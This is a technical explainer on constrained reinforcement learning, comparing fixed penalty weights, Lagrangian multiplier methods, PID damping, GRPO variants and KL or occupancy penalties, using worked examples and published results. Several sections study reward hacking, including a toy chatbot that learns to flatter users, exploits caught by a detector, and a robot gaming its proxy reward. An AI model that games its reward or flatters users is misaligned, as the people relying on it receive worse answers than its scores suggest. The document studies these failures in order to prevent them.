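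Finding a suitable weight can take many training runs, even when one exists. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search for a neural network with at least half of its connections removed. The first two runs kept 25% and 85% of the connections. Five more runs, each with a weight between the two closest so far, brought the result within one percentage point of the target, for a total of seven full training runs to meet one limit on one task. They note that a method that adjusts the weight during training can reach the target in a single run.

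They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, using 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The average was 54% at a weight of 1 and at least 75% at the next weight, 2.15. Of the weights that met the requirement, the one that came closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for a model that hit the 70% target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer sweep might find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. Designers who see a jump like this should try weights between the two values before concluding that the requirement requires a large loss of accuracy.

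### Charging only for the excess

A weighted sum charges for every unit of cost, including costs within the limit. Designers can instead charge only for the excess. In Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this is the basis of an algorithm called P3O, which in effect maximises

J(π) − κ max(0, J_c(π) − d)

Here κ (kappa) is a fixed weight. The penalty is zero when the average cost J_c(π) is at or below the limit d.

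In the two-action example, let p be the share of the time that the system chooses A. The objective is p − κ max(0, p − 0.3). Raising p to 0.3 adds reward without any penalty. Above 0.3, any further increase in p adds an equal amount of reward and a penalty κ times as large, so with any κ above 1 the best policy has p = 0.3 exactly. Because the penalty puts a kink in the objective at the limit, a fixed weight can make this policy the unique optimum, which no weighted sum could do.

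Zhang and colleagues call such a penalty exact because it has the same solutions as the constrained problem at a finite weight. Their theorem requires κ to be at least the largest Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best return would improve for each unit the limit is relaxed. In the example the multiplier is 1, since raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.1 to the best reward.

The theorem is slightly too strong as stated. When κ is exactly 1, every value of p from 0.3 to 1 scores 0.3. The penalised problem then also has solutions that break the limit, so κ must be strictly larger than the multiplier. The proof also assumes that the constrained solution minimises the weighted sum when the weights equal the multipliers, which is false in the cosine example. There the multiplier is 0.58, but κ must exceed 1.73 before 30° becomes the best setting. A finite weight still works,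 but the theorem doesn't give its size.

The kink is essential because, as *CSPO* (2026) points out, smooth penalties, such as a charge on the square of the excess, typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity. With a squared charge in the two-action example, the best p is 0.3 + 1/(2κ), which is 0.4 when κ is 5 and 0.31 when κ is 50. The policy therefore always exceeds the limit a little.

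The penalty must also apply to the average cost, not to the cost at each step. A single choice of A exceeds 0.3 by 0.7. If the penalty applies a weight of κ to that excess at every step, A is worth 1 − 0.7κ, and the system again chooses A always or never, depending on whether κ is below or above about 1.43. The fixed-weight method in the vehicle study penalizes excess at each step, so it has this limitation whenever the requirement is about averages.

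A second theorem shows that setting κ very high raises the worst-case error in P3O's updates. P3O estimates the effect of each update using the states that the old policy visited. The worst-case error from this approximation grows in proportion to κ times the number of constraints, and to the square root of the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Doubling κ therefore doubles the error bound unless each update changes the policy much less.

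Zhang and colleagues rescaled the advantages for reward and cost to a standard range and used κ = 20 for all tasks. They report stable performance across a wide range of κ values. The table compares their method's average results over five random seeds on two tasks with those of a version of PPO that adjusts its penalty weight during training.

| Task (cost limit) | Reward, P3O | Cost, P3O | Reward, adjusted weight | Cost, adjusted weight |
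|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Circle (50) | 253.9 | 46.2 | 189.8 | 27.7 |
| Point Gather (0.5) | 4.57 | 0.51 | 3.49 | 0.48 |

The method with adjusted weights kept its cost well below the limit on the first task, which reduced its reward. P3O had a higher cost on both tasks, and on the second its average cost was very slightly over the limit.

### Fixed weights on robots and games

Some older experiments show how well one weight works across tasks. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained six simulated robots to move while keeping the average torque on their motors below 25%, to make the motors last longer. They compared fixed weights with their own method, RCPO, which adjusts the weight. Each cell gives the average torque followed by the reward.

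| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half Cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

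With a penalty weight of 0.1, Ant kept 77% of its reward but Half Cheetah kept none. Swimmer and Humanoid did not meet the limit at that weight. Tessler and colleagues conclude that choosing a constant weight is not trivial, and these results suggest that a weight tuned on one robot does not reliably work on another.

The evidence that an adjusted weight does better is weaker than it looks. RCPO slightly exceeded the limit on three of the six robots. Walker met the limit with no penalty and earned more than five times the reward it earned with RCPO. The researchers acknowledge that Walker is an exception and that the result on Hopper is unclear. On Ant, the fixed weight of 0.1 did almost as well as RCPO.

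The sweep was also very coarse. The only other fixed weight was 0.00001, which left all six robots above the limit. Half Cheetah's torque was 40.8% at that weight and 13.9% at 0.1, which is 10,000 times larger, so a weight in between might have brought it close to 25%.

A plausible explanation for Half Cheetah's collapse is that an untrained robot earns little by moving, so a weight that would suit a skilled runner can make standing still the best option. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an agent with a large penalty may at first learn only to satisfy the constraint and then get stuck in a poor strategy. If so, a weight that is right for the end of training can be too high at the start.

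Penalties don't always reduce the reward. In Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, designers describe forbidden behaviour as a pattern of actions, such as left, right, left, right. A small program tracks the agent's recent actions and registers a cost whenever they complete the pattern. This allows a penalty on dithering, which no single action reveals. The researchers gave the agent the program's current state as an extra input and tried several fixed weights. With a penalty on dithering, a simulated Half Cheetah produced these averages:

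| Weight | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1,459 | 80.6 |
| Smallest | 2,055 | 73.1 |
| Second smallest | 2,524 | 62.3 |
| Second largest | 1,495 | 43.3 |
| Largest | 639 | 16.7 |

The second-smallest weight raised the reward by 73% and reduced violations, although results at that weight varied widely between runs. Dithering presumably wastes movement, so penalizing it helped the agent learn to run. Larger weights reduced violations further but also lowered the reward.

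Some Atari games showed similar gains. In Breakout, the average score rose from 272 to 315 with a penalty for letting the paddle stray too far from the ball, and violations fell by more than half. But the agent without a penalty also lacked the extra input, and Quint and colleagues chose the weights in this comparison for their high scores, so the penalty may explain only part of the gain. In Space Invaders, the score rose from 605 to 687 with a penalty for letting bullets come too close, although neither agent committed any violations in the evaluation. The Half Cheetah results are more convincing because the agent with a weight of zero had the same extra input as the others.

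### The case for fixed weights

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits behavior designers only want to discourage. A robot's owner may prefer smooth movement without being able to say how much jerkiness is unacceptable. A limit would then impose a precise cutoff that the problem doesn't have. A penalty also suits a rough cost signal with no meaningful threshold.

A fixed weight also keeps the objective from changing while the system learns. Methods that adjust the weight are prone to oscillation and overshoot, which *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies as a cause of constraint violations during training. These problems get worse when each update estimates the cost from a small batch of data, because the estimates are noisy. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which covers teaching robots to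 walk, reports an experiment in which a fixed penalty was the only fixed weighting tested that stayed within the constraints throughout learning. However, this depended on choosing the penalty properly, and the paper's own adaptive method had almost no violations while matching the speed of a robot trained without penalties.

These arguments are weaker when the requirement is a firm limit. The 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* observes that people usually find it easiest to specify a problem using several objectives. For example, a bank's regulator can say what gap in approval rates is acceptable, but probably has no view on how many dollars of profit a percentage point of that gap is worth.

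Ramirez and colleagues also argue that explicit limits make developers more accountable. If a company lowers a penalty weight from 5 to 3, the change can pass for routine tuning, even if its language model becomes more helpful by giving a few more unsafe answers. If the company instead raises the permitted rate of unsafe answers from zero to 1%, anyone who reads the specification can see what changed. A team that prefers a fixed weight can keep most of this accountability by also stating a limit and reporting the measured rate of unsafe answers next to it.

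## Letting training adjust the weight

Designers who can state a limit don't have to search for the weight that enforces it. The Lagrangian method starts with some weight, often zero, and repeats two steps:

1. Improve the policy on the penalised reward r − λc, using the current weight λ.
2. Measure the policy's average cost and update the weight: λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d)).

Here d is the constraint threshold, and η (eta) is now the step size, which sets how fast the weight changes. The weight is kept from falling below 0 because a negative weight would reward the system for incurring the cost.

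### A worked run

Consider again the choice between action A (reward 1, cost 1) and action B (no reward, no cost), with a limit of 0.3 on the average cost. No fixed weight gets the system to choose A 30% of the time. Let η be 0.5, and suppose the system always takes the best action at the current weight. Each time it chooses A, λ rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35, and each time it chooses B, λ falls by 0.15.

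Starting from λ = 0, the system chooses A three times, which takes λ to 1.05. It then chooses B, which brings λ down to 0.90. These are the next ten steps:

| Step | λ | Choice | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | A | 1 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.25 | B | 0 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 1.10 | B | 0 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.95 | A | 1 | 1.30 |
| 9 | 1.30 | B | 0 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.15 | B | 0 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1.00 | B (a tie) | 0 | 0.85 |
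| 12 | 0.85 | A | 1 | 1.20 |
| 13 | 1.20 | B | 0 | 1.05 |
| 14 | 1.05 | B | 0 | 0.90 |

After step 14, λ is back at 0.90 and the cycle repeats. The system chooses A in three steps out of ten, so its average cost is 0.3 and its average reward is 0.3, the most that the limit allows.

A smaller step size shrinks the swings in λ but not the swings in behaviour. With η = 0.05, λ eventually stays within 0.04 of 1, yet the system still chooses either A or B outright at each step. It also chooses A 29 times before it first chooses B, so the early violations last much longer.

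### Why the last policy can break the limit

The average cost comes out at the allowed 0.3 per step because λ tracks the total excess cost. After four steps, the total cost is 3 and the allowance is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Multiplying the excess of 1.8 by η gives λ = 0.90. Since λ never exceeds 1.35 in this example, the total excess never exceeds 2.7, so the average excess after K steps is at most 2.7/K.

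But each policy in the run either always chooses A and breaks the limit, or always chooses B and earns nothing. Neither is right, and a team that stops training and deploys the last policy gets one of them.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same thing with an agent that moves between a base and two regions. Its goal is to spend as much time as possible at the base, where it can't stay for two steps in a row, while spending at least a third of its time in each region. The best policy picks at random between the two moves available at each step, but training didn't find it. The policy instead switched between always leaving the first region and always staying there. Averaged over the rounds of training, the agent spent a third of its time in that region, but it didn't do so in any single round.

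The switches also came late with an ordinary learning algorithm. In one run, the multiplier passed the switching point at about round 382,000, but the policy did not change until about round 390,000 because it had to relearn the other behaviour.

Their solution is a policy that observes the current multipliers, which the deployed system must keep updating according to its own costs. They prove that the policy's long-run average cost meets the limit, and that its reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks as η shrinks. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met all four requirements. The method works only if the system can still measure the cost after deployment, which is difficult for a lender whose borrowers take years to repay or default.

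Another option is to save many policies from training and draw one at random for each long stretch of use. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that storing that many neural networks is impractical. They also give a formula that averages the policies' action probabilities, but this can break the limit. In their example, the right mixture spends two-thirds of the time following a policy that favours the base, and one-sixth following each of two policies that stay in a region. If the first policy visits the regions equally, averaging the three policies' probabilities makes the agent spend 45% of its time at the base and only 27% in each region.

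### What a zero duality gap promises

For a given weight λ, take the highest value that any policy achieves on

J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

This value is never below the best return within the limit, because the second term never lowers the score of a policy that meets the limit. So every weight gives an upper bound on that return, and the dual problem is to find the weight that gives the lowest bound. In the two-action example, the bound is 1 − 0.7λ for weights up to 1 and 0.3λ for larger ones. It is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.3. The best return within the limit is also 0.3, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the best return within the limit, is zero.

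*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds for any constrained decision process with bounded rewards, provided that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. It holds because policies can be blended. Given any two policies, there is a third whose visits to each state and choices of each action are a weighted average of theirs. The set of achievable trade-offs is therefore convex. The paper also shows that the gap stays small for neural networks that can approximate any policy closely. The single-angle model in the previous section cannot blend its settings, and its gap is large. Its lowest loss within the limit is 0.87, but the best lower bound is 0.5.

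A zero gap means designers can find the right multipliers by solving a convex problem with one unknown per limit, but they still may not get the right policy. In the two-action example, every policy scores 0.3 at λ = 1. Two years after the first paper, the same four researchers used the monitoring example to show that finding the right policy among those that tie can be as hard as solving the original problem. If only one policy is best at the right multipliers, the ordinary method approaches it.

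Language model training often includes a small penalty for straying from a reference policy, and this penalty can break the ties. Suppose the reference policy chooses A half the time, and the penalty is β times the KL divergence from it. The optimal policy then chooses A with odds of e^((1−λ)/β) to 1. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the multiplier λ settles at about 1.085 within six steps, after which the system chooses A 30% of the time. With β = 0.02, the policy changes so sharply with λ that the oscillation returns.

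### Three speeds of learning

In practice, training only partly improves the policy before the weight changes again. RCPO, the method that Tessler and colleagues compared with fixed weights, deals with this by learning at three speeds:

- The critic learns fastest. It predicts the discounted return on r − λc.
- The policy learns more slowly, using the critic's predictions.
- The multiplier changes slowest, so that the policy has time to adapt to each new value.

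The multiplier's update uses the measured cost, such as a robot's average torque, not the critic's discounted estimate, so the limit applies to the quantity the designers specified.

Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy that meets the limit, provided that the step sizes shrink at suitable rates and that reducing the discounted cost can't leave the policy stuck above the limit. The second condition may hold for a robot that can stand still, since using no torque meets any torque limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn to walk.

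The robot experiments departed from the theory. The critic's listed learning rate, 0.00015, was lower than the policy's, 0.0003. The multiplier's learning rate was 0.0000005. It was supposed to decay to avoid oscillation, but at the stated decay rate it would fall by only about 0.1% over a million updates.

The best policy within the limit is the same at any reward scale, and Tessler and colleagues also describe RCPO as unaffected by scale. But the multiplier that enforces the limit grows in proportion to the reward, and a larger multiplier takes longer to reach. If action A earned a reward of 10 instead of 1, λ would have to rise to 10, and the system would choose A 29 times instead of three before first choosing B. Stooke and colleagues saw this effect in simulated robots and corrected for it by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Learning was then nearly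 identical whether they divided or multiplied the rewards by 10.

### Damping the oscillation

Some of the oscillation comes from the update rule. Let p be the share of the time that the system chooses A, and suppose training changes p gradually. The penalised reward is p(1 − λ), so p rises at a rate of 1 − λ, and λ rises at a rate proportional to p − 0.3. Together, these rules accelerate p towards 0.3 in proportion to its distance from 0.3, so p keeps oscillating like a pendulum without friction.

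Stooke and colleagues borrow a remedy from control engineering called PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Each round, they set

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × sum + K_D × rise)

The three K values are constants that designers choose.

- The proportional term uses the current excess, cost − d. It acts like friction on the pendulum, because it raises the weight as soon as the cost goes over the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost drops below.
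- The integral term uses the running sum of past excesses, which never goes below zero. On its own, it is the ordinary multiplier update. It supplies the lasting weight that remains once the cost has settled at the limit.
- The derivative term uses the rise in cost since the last round, and ignores falls. It can raise the weight before the cost reaches the limit.

Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 30 to 40, and the running sum is 100. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.05, the weight is 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3. If the cost then drops to 20, the weight falls to −0.5 + 0.95 = 0.45. With the integral term alone, the weight would have fallen only from 1 to 0.95, and would have kept pushing the cost down long after it fell below the limit.

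The researchers tested this on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. With only the integral term, a high K_I removed the swings in cost, but the weight jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. In a task with a four-legged robot, adding the proportional term removed most of the swings at any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high at any K_I below 0.1. In all four tasks they studied, the proportional term reduced total violations over a wide range of K_I. PID control adds two constants to choose, but makes the results less sensitive to K_I.

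Recent work on language models addresses the same problem, because developers deploy the last policy rather than an average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that simultaneous updates can move further from the solution at every step. In the simplest version of the paper's example, with a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, or 64% after 100 steps.

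Their remedy is to make provisional updates to the policy and the multiplier, then return to where the step began and make the real updates, using the provisional values as a forecast. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one if each update is exact and the policy can assign any probabilities to the possible answers. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

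### Combining reward and cost in GRPO

Because GRPO standardises scores within each group of attempts, designers can combine the reward and cost first and then standardise the result, or they can standardise each one separately and then combine them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows that combining first changes the weight that applies to the standardised cost. The effective weight is

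λ × σ_c / σ_S

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the cost within the group and σ_S is that of the combined score, r − λc.

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and incur costs of 1, 0, 1 and 0. With λ = 0.1, the effective weight is also about 0.1. But if all four attempts earn the same reward, only the cost varies, so σ_S equals λσ_c and the effective weight is 1. It would still be 1 with λ = 0.001, so lowering the multiplier in such a group doesn't weaken the penalty unless the multiplier reaches zero.

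The researchers tested both orders in a grid world with limits of 1% on stepping in lava and on letting the battery run low. When they combined first, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they standardised first, the rates rose towards the limits and learning was more consistent between runs.

Standardising first has a drawback too, because it penalises rarer violations more heavily. If one attempt in a group of eight breaks a rule, its standardised cost is 2.6, but if four do, each one's is 1. As a result, λ no longer sets a fixed amount of reward to subtract for each violation. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective.

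A larger test involved training a vision-language model to plan a car's path. The reward was for progress and comfort, and the designers set a 1% limit on each of three violations: at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The first two results columns below are for recorded scenes.

| Method | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Overall score, recorded scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
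|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, hand-set weights, standardised first | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, multipliers, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO, multipliers, standardised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO, multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Multipliers did better than hand-set weights, and standardising before combining did better than the reverse order. PPO with multipliers had the fewest collisions and the best score on synthetic scenes, but it also has to train a critic. No method reached the 99% target for either of these two requirements, so setting a limit in training does not guarantee that it will be met on new scenes.

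A test on school mathematics problems deliberately rewarded a poor proxy, short solutions, while separate constraints required correct answers in the right format. With a 7-billion-parameter model, combining before standardising produced solutions averaging 120 tokens, 73.1% of them correct. Standardising before combining produced solutions averaging 257 tokens, 88.7% of them correct, so it did worse on the proxy reward but much better on what users want. PPO with multipliers was about as accurate as standardising first with this model (89.1%), but much less accurate with a 3-billion-parameter model (64.2%, compared with 80.2% for standardising first).

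### Choosing the threshold

Designers who set a threshold instead of a weight have to decide how many violations they will accept, rather than how much reward they would give up to avoid one. This is still a value judgement, and training can't make it for them. If a bank sets its limit at a 3-point gap in approval rates, training only adjusts the weight to hold the gap there.

Thresholds are easier to discuss when they are rates. Roy and colleagues note that researchers in an earlier study of simulated robots had to train without limits first to find out what costs were typical. With the 0-or-1 cost signals that Roy and colleagues recommend, designers can write down an acceptable rate, but they need to say what it is a rate of, such as steps or episodes. If episodes last 80 steps, a limit of 1% of steps would allow a robot to step in lava once in 80% of its episodes.

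The threshold must also allow for the detector's mistakes. The earlier detector flags 80% of exploits and 5% of honest work, so if the system exploits its reward 2% of the time, the detector flags 6.5% of its attempts. Designers who want to hold exploits to 2% should therefore set d at 6.5%. A threshold of 2% would be impossible to meet, because the detector flags 5% of attempts even when all of them are honest.

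Small samples make low limits hard to enforce. If the true rate is 1%, a batch of 64 attempts contains no violations about half the time, so the multiplier falls after those batches and jumps after the others. Larger batches or a smaller η would reduce these swings.

Two trial runs can show whether a threshold is sensible. If the system meets the threshold when trained with no penalty, the constraint will have little effect. If it can't meet the threshold even when trained only to reduce the constrained quantity, no weight will help. A useful threshold lies between the levels reached in these two runs, with some room above the lower one.

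When the multiplier settles, its value estimates how much proxy return the system would gain from a slightly looser limit. A high value isn't necessarily a reason to relax the limit, because the gain may come from an exploit that the designers want to stop.

### Several limits at once

Each limit gets its own multiplier. Roy and colleagues used these multipliers to train the video-game character after none of 343 combinations of fixed weights had worked. They expanded the task to five requirements, and the character could learn to meet any one of them while still reaching its goal. When they imposed all five at once, it met them but failed to reach the goal.

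A lender required to keep the gaps for all three fairness criteria near zero could fail in the same way, meeting the requirement by refusing everyone.

Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a constraint that the character reach its goal in 99% of episodes. It then learned to do so while meeting the other requirements. For a lender, the equivalent constraint might be to approve at least 80% of the people who would repay.

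They also normalised the multipliers so that they and the main reward's weight always add up to 1. If five constraints have equal multipliers, the main reward's weight can fall to perhaps 3%. They therefore gave the main reward its own weight or the success constraint's multiplier, whichever was larger. In the same example, this would raise its weight to about 16%. The character learned to reach its goal much faster with this change.

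Sometimes no policy can meet all the limits. If action B in the earlier example also had a cost of 0.4, the average cost could never fall to 0.3, and λ would rise by at least 0.05 at every step. Roy and colleagues tested an impossible limit by requiring the character never to touch the ground. Learning stayed stable with normalisation. Without it, the multiplier grew until learning broke down, and performance didn't recover when they replaced the impossible limit with a feasible one.

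Stable training doesn't resolve the conflict, though. Suppose half of group A's applicants and a fifth of group B's would repay their loans. A bank wants to approve at least 80% of those people in each group, approve at most 5% of those who would default, and keep the groups' approval rates within 3 points of each other. To meet the first two goals, it must approve at least 40% of group A and at most 24% of group B, so the rates differ by at least 16 points.

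Training on these limits would keep raising at least one multiplier. If the designers cap the multipliers, as Tessler and colleagues do when they can't assume that the limit is achievable, any constraint whose multiplier reaches its cap becomes an ordinary fixed penalty. Which limit is violated then depends on the caps and on the units, since a gap measured in percentage points raises its multiplier 100 times as fast as the same gap measured as a fraction. It is better for the bank to find the conflict beforehand and choose which limit to relax.

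## Penalising distance from a trusted policy

Designers can name a fairness gap, a covered cell or a deleted test before training starts, but often they can't name the exploit because the system hasn't found it yet. They can still penalise the system for straying from a reference policy whose behaviour they trust. Designers usually write or train a proxy reward with ordinary behaviour in mind, so it is most likely to mislead when behaviour becomes unusual. For a language model, the reference policy is normally the model as it was just before reinforcement learning.

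### What the KL penalty charges

The usual charge is β·KL(π‖π_ref), where β (beta) is the penalty weight, π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference policy. For a single prompt, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a))

The sum runs over every possible answer a. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a chatbot can give a plain answer, a detailed one, or one that merely flatters the user. Two new policies each give the plain answer 30 points less often than the reference policy does:

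| Answer | Reference | More detail | More flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Detailed | 39.9% | 69.9% | 39.9% |
| Flattering | 0.1% | 0.1% | 30.1% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

The policy with more flattery receives a penalty eight times as large, because it makes a very rare answer 301 times as common. The penalty would be the same if that answer were unusually good instead of bad.

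Suppose a reward model scores the three answers 1, 2 and 4, while their true values are 1, 2 and 0. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each reference probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| | Plain | Detailed | Flattering | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| β = 10 | 57.6% | 42.3% | 0.1% | 1.43 | 1.42 |
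| β = 0.5 | 15.2% | 74.6% | 10.2% | 2.05 | 1.64 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.3% | 11.8% | 87.9% | 3.75 | 0.24 |

With β at 10, the chatbot learns almost nothing. At 0.5, its answers are far more detailed and better overall, though they include some flattery. At 0.25, flattery dominates. The proxy score keeps rising down the table, so it can't be used to detect this problem.

### The rise and fall of the true score

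Reward-model overoptimisation means training past the point where raising the reward model's score stops improving the true objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it on language models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its output the gold score. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score throughout.

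The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)
- Best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score: d(a − bd)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers, and returns to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

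For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse in the regions that optimisation moves the policy towards. Random error alone would not cause a fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising on average, at half the rate of the proxy.

Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score that a policy could reach, but the KL penalty did not. At any distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever β was. The penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting policy, much as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. A team watching only the proxy would have thought the penalty was helping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive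 to training settings.

KL divergence also proved a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. A small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL, and a large change can be irrelevant to the reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods well when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. Adding a correction for answer length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but didn't eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. In their survey, Wang and colleagues conclude that limits on drift can't fix an unreliable reward, and recommend combining such limits with changes to the reward.

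### A definition based on correlation

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reward models as at best correlated with a chatbot's performance in use. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses such a correlation to define reward hacking. In its definition, a reward is a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

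This definition is much less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable. It fits the traffic controller described earlier. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation gave no information about what would happen if one did.

The definition also suggests measuring distance by the situations a policy reaches, as well as by its choices in each one. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance at every step of falling into a pit it can't leave, and training raises this to 0.2%. Over 1,000 steps, the average share of time spent in the pit rises from 37% to 57%, but the robot's choices at each step hardly change, and the average KL divergence per step is only about 0.0002. If a faulty proxy gives a reward of 1 for each step in the pit, the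 average reward per step rises by 0.2, while a KL penalty with weight β subtracts only about 0.0002β.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty based only on action probabilities, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalised score but lowers the true return. They therefore compare occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time it spends in state s taking action a. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, comparing occupancy measures is the same as comparing answer probabilities. The two comparisons differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

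### How much of a proxy gain is real

The paper's main theorem uses the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ (μ − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

Let D be its square root and ρ (rho) the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × D) / ρ

Each gain is relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reward in question.

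The proof splits the standardised proxy into ρ times the standardised true reward and a leftover error, which has variance 1 − ρ² under the reference policy. When the policy changes, the average error can rise by at most D times the error's standard deviation under the reference policy. Subtracting this maximum increase from the proxy gain gives a lower bound on ρ times the true gain.

To maximise this bound, designers penalise D with a weight of

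λ = σ√(1 − ρ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. Suppose a new policy has a proxy gain of 0.8 and a distance D of 1:

| Correlation | Weight | Minimum true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44σ | +0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.95σ | −0.51 |

With the strong correlation, the policy must be better than the reference. With the weak one, it may still be better, but the theorem doesn't rule out a loss of half a standard deviation.

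The proxy gain cannot exceed D. When the correlation is 0.3, the theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is at least 95% of its maximum for that distance. At a penalty weight of σ, no policy scores higher than the reference.

The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy sometimes reaches. To calculate ρ, designers also need the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

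### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the occupancy ratio with a second network, trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. They tested the penalty on a chatbot, a small world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and three tasks from Pan and colleagues. The tomato robot earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered to it. In the insulin task, they swapped the earlier roles, so that health is the true objective and cost is the proxy. The table gives the median true return over five runs.

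| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its reference policy, the one it started from or was meant to improve on. The ordinary KL penalty prevented most of the damage but did not clearly improve on the reference in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The occupancy penalty improved on the reference in all four tasks that involve a sequence of actions. The gain in the pandemic task was small compared with what was possible, since a policy trained on the true reward reached −2.65.

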